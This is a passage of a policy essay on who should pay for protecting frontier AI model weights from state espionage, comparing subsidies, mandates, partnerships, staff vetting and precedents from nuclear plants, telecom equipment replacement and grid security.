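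Some people wanted federal forces to guard the plants instead. The commission replied that it had no power to order this. It added that the arrangement would be unwise, because a plant would then have two groups of staff under different commanders, which could make the reactor less safe in an attack. It also declined to set a precise boundary between the company's duties and the government's, and preferred joint planning.

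### A line between SL4 and SL5

Copying the 1967 rule would excuse AI developers from too much, because the attackers that SL4 should stop also work for foreign governments. Dividing responsibility by the attackers' capabilities makes more sense. Gekker and colleagues think companies can reach SL4 with private money, but stopping the top-priority state operations that SL5 adds requires powers that companies don't have. The developer could therefore be responsible for security up to SL4 and share responsibility with the government for anything beyond that.

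But SL5 also includes many things that a company can buy, such as shielded rooms and an isolated network. A developer needs the government for only some tasks, such as counterintelligence, designating protected sites and testing defences with secret attack methods. It may be better for the government to do those tasks and the developer to do the rest. The developer would still have little commercial reason to build such expensive defences, so dividing the work this way doesn't settle who should pay for them.

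The division of responsibility in nuclear security also depends on the government protecting plants against the threats that operators don't have to cover. A country that bombs an American reactor risks a war, so the armed forces protect the plant even when no soldiers are nearby. Spies, by contrast, work in secret, and their governments can deny involvement. The FBI is responsible for catching them on American soil, but no agency appears to have a duty to keep them out of a particular data centre. If the law excused developers from SL5 without assigning the remaining protection to an agency, nobody would be responsible for it.

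The line between what developers pay for and what the government pays for could also move over time. The nuclear commission says it may demand more of plants as private guards become more capable. If chips that meet SL5 became ordinary products, a regulator could likewise expect developers to buy them without government help.

### What partnerships could provide

Gekker and colleagues describe five forms of public-private partnership, in which government and companies share the cost, facilities or expertise of a joint task.

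| Form | What the government contributes | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sites | Protected land, and buildings that meet military specifications | A developer trains its most sensitive models at an Energy Department site |
| Red teams (authorised attackers) | Secret attack methods and knowledge of foreign spies | An agency tries to break in, then tells the developer what to fix |
| Shared research | Support for long projects that companies neglect | Better cryptography and secure system design |
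| Joint standards | Expertise, and trials of possible rules | A pilot scheme tests how to audit access to model weights |
| Direct funding | Grants or subsidies | Taxpayers cover part of the cost of SL5 |

Experts ranked partnerships sixth in importance among all AI security priorities, but not among the ten most cost-effective. "Cost" in that ranking includes the effort of organising a project, which probably lowered their position. Partnerships can also take decades, and many existing US ones have contracts of more than 20 years. The ranking is based on a workshop with 14 participants and on seven further experts' judgements of how difficult each project would be, so small differences in rank mean little.

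Three of the paper's authors work at the security company Irregular, and two of them co-founded it and own shares in it. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations, including partnerships, could expand Irregular's market. RAND told independent reviewers about these interests and had them look for bias. The conflict hardly affects the claim that only a government can run a counterintelligence service, but it is a good reason to get a second opinion on how much public money SL5 would need.

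### What the US government provides so far

The largest existing partnerships are about land and electricity. In July 2026 the investment firm Brookfield won the right to develop a data centre campus at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The project will cost more than $100 billion, all privately funded, and should be finished in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The announcement covers power, jobs and land but not the protection of AI models.

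A data centre of the same kind has been planned since March for another former uranium plant, at Portsmouth in Ohio, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). A third is planned for Savannah River in South Carolina, where the contractor Amentum is to negotiate a lease, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). For now, the Department of Energy has turned down proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so that it can concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah (Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

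The Department of Energy owns the land and could make security a condition of its leases, which it was still working to complete for Portsmouth and Paducah in August. The government once made material for bombs at these sites, but that history doesn't make a data centre there secure. Including shielding and secure entrances in the plans now would be much cheaper than rebuilding the sites after 2031.

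The government also shares intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) says that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies and that it is working with the companies to counter them (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned about Chinese distillation of American models (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Such warnings are useful, but SL5 would do little to stop distillation, which needs only a model's answers. None of these agencies seems to have published what its help to AI companies costs.

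Developers have been hiring former government experts. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff. These people know how spies work, but they no longer have the legal powers or access to new intelligence that they had in government.

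### Government vetting of staff

Ordinary employers' checks of criminal records and past jobs may not expose a spy with a false identity. Gekker and colleagues point to North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs at American companies. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors that applicants using false identities have targeted it and that it expects more of them.

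Governments could help by extending security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or by running only selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence. The selected checks would suit AI developers better, because a full clearance is generally open only to US citizens and a company normally needs classified government work before its staff can apply. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, also favour vetting based on risk, which they think would let American developers keep recruiting the world's best researchers.

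Vetting is cheap compared with buildings and chips. A top-secret investigation has cost the government roughly $5,000 to $6,000 in recent years, so checking 2,000 people would cost at most about $12 million. The delay is a bigger problem for developers, since a good candidate may take another job while waiting. That delay may be shrinking, as the US clearance agency says AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The experts in the Gekker study ranked government vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness.

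The files are themselves a risk. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, recalled in a 2024 talk that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office. Clearance forms ask about debts, relationships and foreign contacts, and a spy could use the answers to blackmail someone. A similar database of AI researchers would be valuable to the intelligence services it was meant to keep out. The government could reduce the danger by deleting most of the details after each decision and telling the company only the result.

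Vetting can also be unfair. A researcher with parents in China may get a worse result than a colleague who is just as trustworthy, and officials may not be able to explain why. Researchers would need a way to appeal, or the best of them might go to countries that don't require vetting.

### What a subsidy would cost

The worked example shows how much public money a subsidy might take. If the government pays a share s of all security spending, the company's total cost is its own share of the bill plus its remaining expected loss:

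total cost = (1 − s)z + vL / (az + 1)

It then chooses to spend

z = (√(avL / (1 − s)) − 1) / a

The company's loss L is a tenth of society's, so it will choose what is best for society only if it pays a tenth of the cost of protection (1 − s = 0.1) and the subsidy covers the other 90%. Spending on protection then rises from $4.3 billion to $18 billion, of which taxpayers provide $16.2 billion. If protection were ten times as expensive, the subsidy would still be 90%, but taxpayers would provide $39 billion.

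A mandate, meaning an enforced legal duty, would achieve the same security at no cost to taxpayers. Several arrangements fall in between. Every arrangement in the table except the one in the first row reduces the risk of theft from 6.3% to 2%.

| Arrangement | Public pays | Company pays | Effect on the company, including its remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | Nothing | $4.3 billion | None |
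| Mandate alone | Nothing | $18 billion | $9.4 billion worse off |
| Mandate, with half the cost shared | $9 billion | $9 billion | $0.4 billion worse off |
| Fixed payment for reaching the target | $9.4 billion | $8.6 billion | None |
| 90% subsidy above the first $4.3 billion | $12.3 billion | $5.7 billion | $3 billion better off |
| 90% subsidy on everything | $16.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $6.8 billion better off |

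The simple subsidy is the most expensive arrangement because it also pays for security that the company would have bought anyway. With the subsidy, the company cuts its own spending from $4.3 billion to $1.8 billion. Subsidizing only extra spending avoids some of this waste, but officials would have to know how much the company would have spent without help, and the company would have an incentive to understate it.

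Under the fixed payment, the company gets $9.4 billion if it reaches the target and nothing if it falls short. This is just enough to make up for its loss, so a real offer would have to be slightly higher. Officials would need a good estimate of the company's costs and an audit that could confirm whether it reached the target. Such audits are not yet available for the higher security levels.

A company that loses $9.4 billion to a mandate may cut research, raise prices or move abroad. But the taxes that fund a subsidy also do damage, because they discourage work and investment. The White House budget office's 1992 guidance estimated this damage at 25 cents for each dollar raised, which would add about $4 billion to the cost of the full subsidy.

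Real costs could be very different. Ladish guessed in 2024 that protection against top state attackers would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but he stressed that the figure wasn't well calibrated. Budgets have grown enormously since then, but the price of a shielded building or a background check has not, so the share should be lower now.

### Grants, tax credits and other ways to pay

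A grant can pay for specific work before it is done, such as research into safer chips. It works best for research that companies neglect because the results would also help their rivals. The government bears the risk that the project fails.

Tax credits need less paperwork, but they are seldom large enough. Congress gives chip factories a 35% credit. In the worked example, a credit of that size would raise the company's security spending only from $4.3 billion to $5.8 billion. This would still be a good use of $2 billion of public money, because it would cut society's expected loss by $12 billion, but the company's spending would fall far short of the cost of SL5. A developer with no taxable profit gets nothing from a credit unless the government pays it out in cash. Accountants would also relabel ordinary computer spending as security.

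A purchase guarantee is a government's promise to buy a product if someone makes it. The government could, for example, commit to renting computers at SL5 for ten years and pay nothing until a site passed inspection. Since 2004 the US has used such promises to get vaccines and drugs against biological weapons. In 2006 it cancelled an $877 million contract with VaxGen after the company fell behind on an anthrax vaccine, which avoided most of the cost but left the government without the vaccine. A large developer could borrow against a guarantee more easily than a small one.

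A shared facility could save the most money, because several developers could use the same guards, shielded walls and inspectors. The joint SL5 data centres that Nevo proposes would cost tens of billions of dollars, which five companies could pay more easily than one. However, rivals would have to trust the operator to keep their systems separate, and a spy who got into the shared systems might reach all of their models.

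Finally, developers can pass the cost on to customers. If a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue spread the extra $13.7 billion over five years, it would need to raise prices by 5% to 6%. Foreign customers would share the cost, which they don't do through American taxes. But a developer can raise prices only if its rivals face the same costs, so this method depends on a mandate.

### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

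The US government has paid private companies to remove a foreign espionage risk before. Under a 2020 law, it offered to reimburse smaller phone and internet companies for replacing equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. US officials feared the equipment could help China spy on calls or shut networks down. Many rural companies had bought it legally because it was cheap.

The Federal Communications Commission first estimated that eligible companies would need about $1.6 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. The commission later approved $4.98 billion in costs, partly because Congress had opened the programme to larger companies, so each applicant could get only about 40% of its approved costs. In 2024 the commission's chair told Congress that 40% of the recipients could not finish without more money. That December, Congress let the commission borrow the missing $3.08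 billion and repay it by auctioning radio frequencies.

The programme removed thousands of pieces of suspect equipment from American networks, but the funding gap lasted more than two years. A half-funded SL5 project could be worse, because a partly isolated network gives little protection against a top state agency. The cost of SL5 would also be harder to estimate than the cost of replacing phone masts, because nobody has built SL5 for a frontier developer.

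Congress limited reimbursement to companies with at most ten million customers, so the largest ones had to cover their own costs. A similar limit would exclude most frontier developers. The rural companies also had a better claim to public money than AI developers do. The government changed the rules after those companies had bought their equipment, whereas AI developers keep building more valuable models knowing that spies want them.

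### How electricity customers pay for grid security

Electricity companies recover their costs differently. In 2008, US federal regulators approved mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid's large power plants and transmission lines. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019, one group of companies accepted a $10 million penalty for 127 violations.

Many utilities have a local monopoly, and regulators set their prices. If a regulator agrees that a security expense was reasonable, the company can recover it from customers. There seems to be no national total for these costs. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the standards, has a budget of more than $100 million a year, which also comes from electricity users. In 2023 federal regulators also let companies recover some voluntary security spending on favourable terms.

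No publicly known cyberattack has cut off power to American homes. This is only weak evidence that the standards work, since a foreign state may prefer to save such an attack for a war. Hackers linked to China spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, before the utility removed them. Most local distribution networks like Littleton's fall outside the federal standards. The utility learned of the break-in from the FBI, which shows that government intelligence can add to a company's own defences.

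AI developers couldn't recover their costs as reliably as utilities can, because they have no captive customers and no regulator guarantees their prices. If a developer used a model only for its own research, the buyers of its other products would have to pay to protect that model. But a developer that pays out of its own profits has a reason to find the cheapest safe design, whereas utilities usually earn a regulated profit on what they build, which can tempt them to build too much.

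### Is it fair to subsidise some of the world's richest companies?

The full subsidy in the example is about 1% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, so a company of that size could pay for the security itself. Taxpayers who never use its products may reasonably ask why they should pay instead.

Arnold would present the money as a strategic co-investment rather than a gift. If it is an investment, taxpayers should get something back. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive as grants. A similar deal with an AI developer could repay the public if the company did well. But it would also make the government a part-owner of a company that it regulates and buys from, and officials might hesitate to fine that company.

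The argument for public funding is stronger when the work benefits everyone. If taxpayers fund a better way to protect weights in a chip's memory, every developer can use it, including future ones, whereas paying for the guards at one company's data centre mostly benefits that company's owners.

Subsidies could also entrench the companies already ahead. Only a developer with a frontier model has much to protect, so today's leaders would get nearly all the money and the first places at any secure site. But a mandate without subsidies could be even harder on newcomers, because a start-up worth $10 billion can't spend $18 billion on security. A shared site that any qualified developer could rent on published terms would help small companies most, but the operator would have to keep some space free for them, which is expensive when computing power is scarce.

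Public help may also lead developers to spend less on their own security staff and systems, because they expect the government to keep spies out. Officials could prevent this by paying for SL5 only after an audit confirms that the company has reached SL4 at its own expense.

### Protection and control

Companies that accept government protection may lose some of their independence. The NSA helps AI companies defend against foreign spies, but a senior official said in August that the agency also wanted access to "all" of their models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's recent efforts to rein in AI to a secret regulatory regime. A developer that relies on the NSA for its security would find it harder to refuse that access or resist those efforts.

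A government has even more power over a developer if it owns the building where the developer trains its models. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could end a contract and discourage other companies from using Anthropic's products. If Anthropic had trained its models on a federal site, officials could also have threatened to end its lease. A future administration might use the same threat to make a developer drop its limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

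Government protection can also fail, so a developer could give up much of its independence and still have its models stolen. Ladish points out that China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, although the US had spent more than $50 billion on the designs and badly wanted to keep them secret. The thieves started with some of the less secure companies in the supply chain.

Gekker and colleagues want written rules on who decides what, and independent audits, perhaps under a joint board of government and industry so that neither side dominates. Keeping the agency that protects a developer separate from those that test or use its models would also help, as would a law barring that agency from using its access for anything but protection. Such rules are hard to enforce when much of the work is secret, so the board would need members with security clearances who don't report to the agency.

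Developers could also keep their own buildings and guards, as nuclear companies do, and accept only intelligence, background checks and test attacks from the government. Officials would then have less leverage over developers, but developers would have to pay for most of the security themselves.
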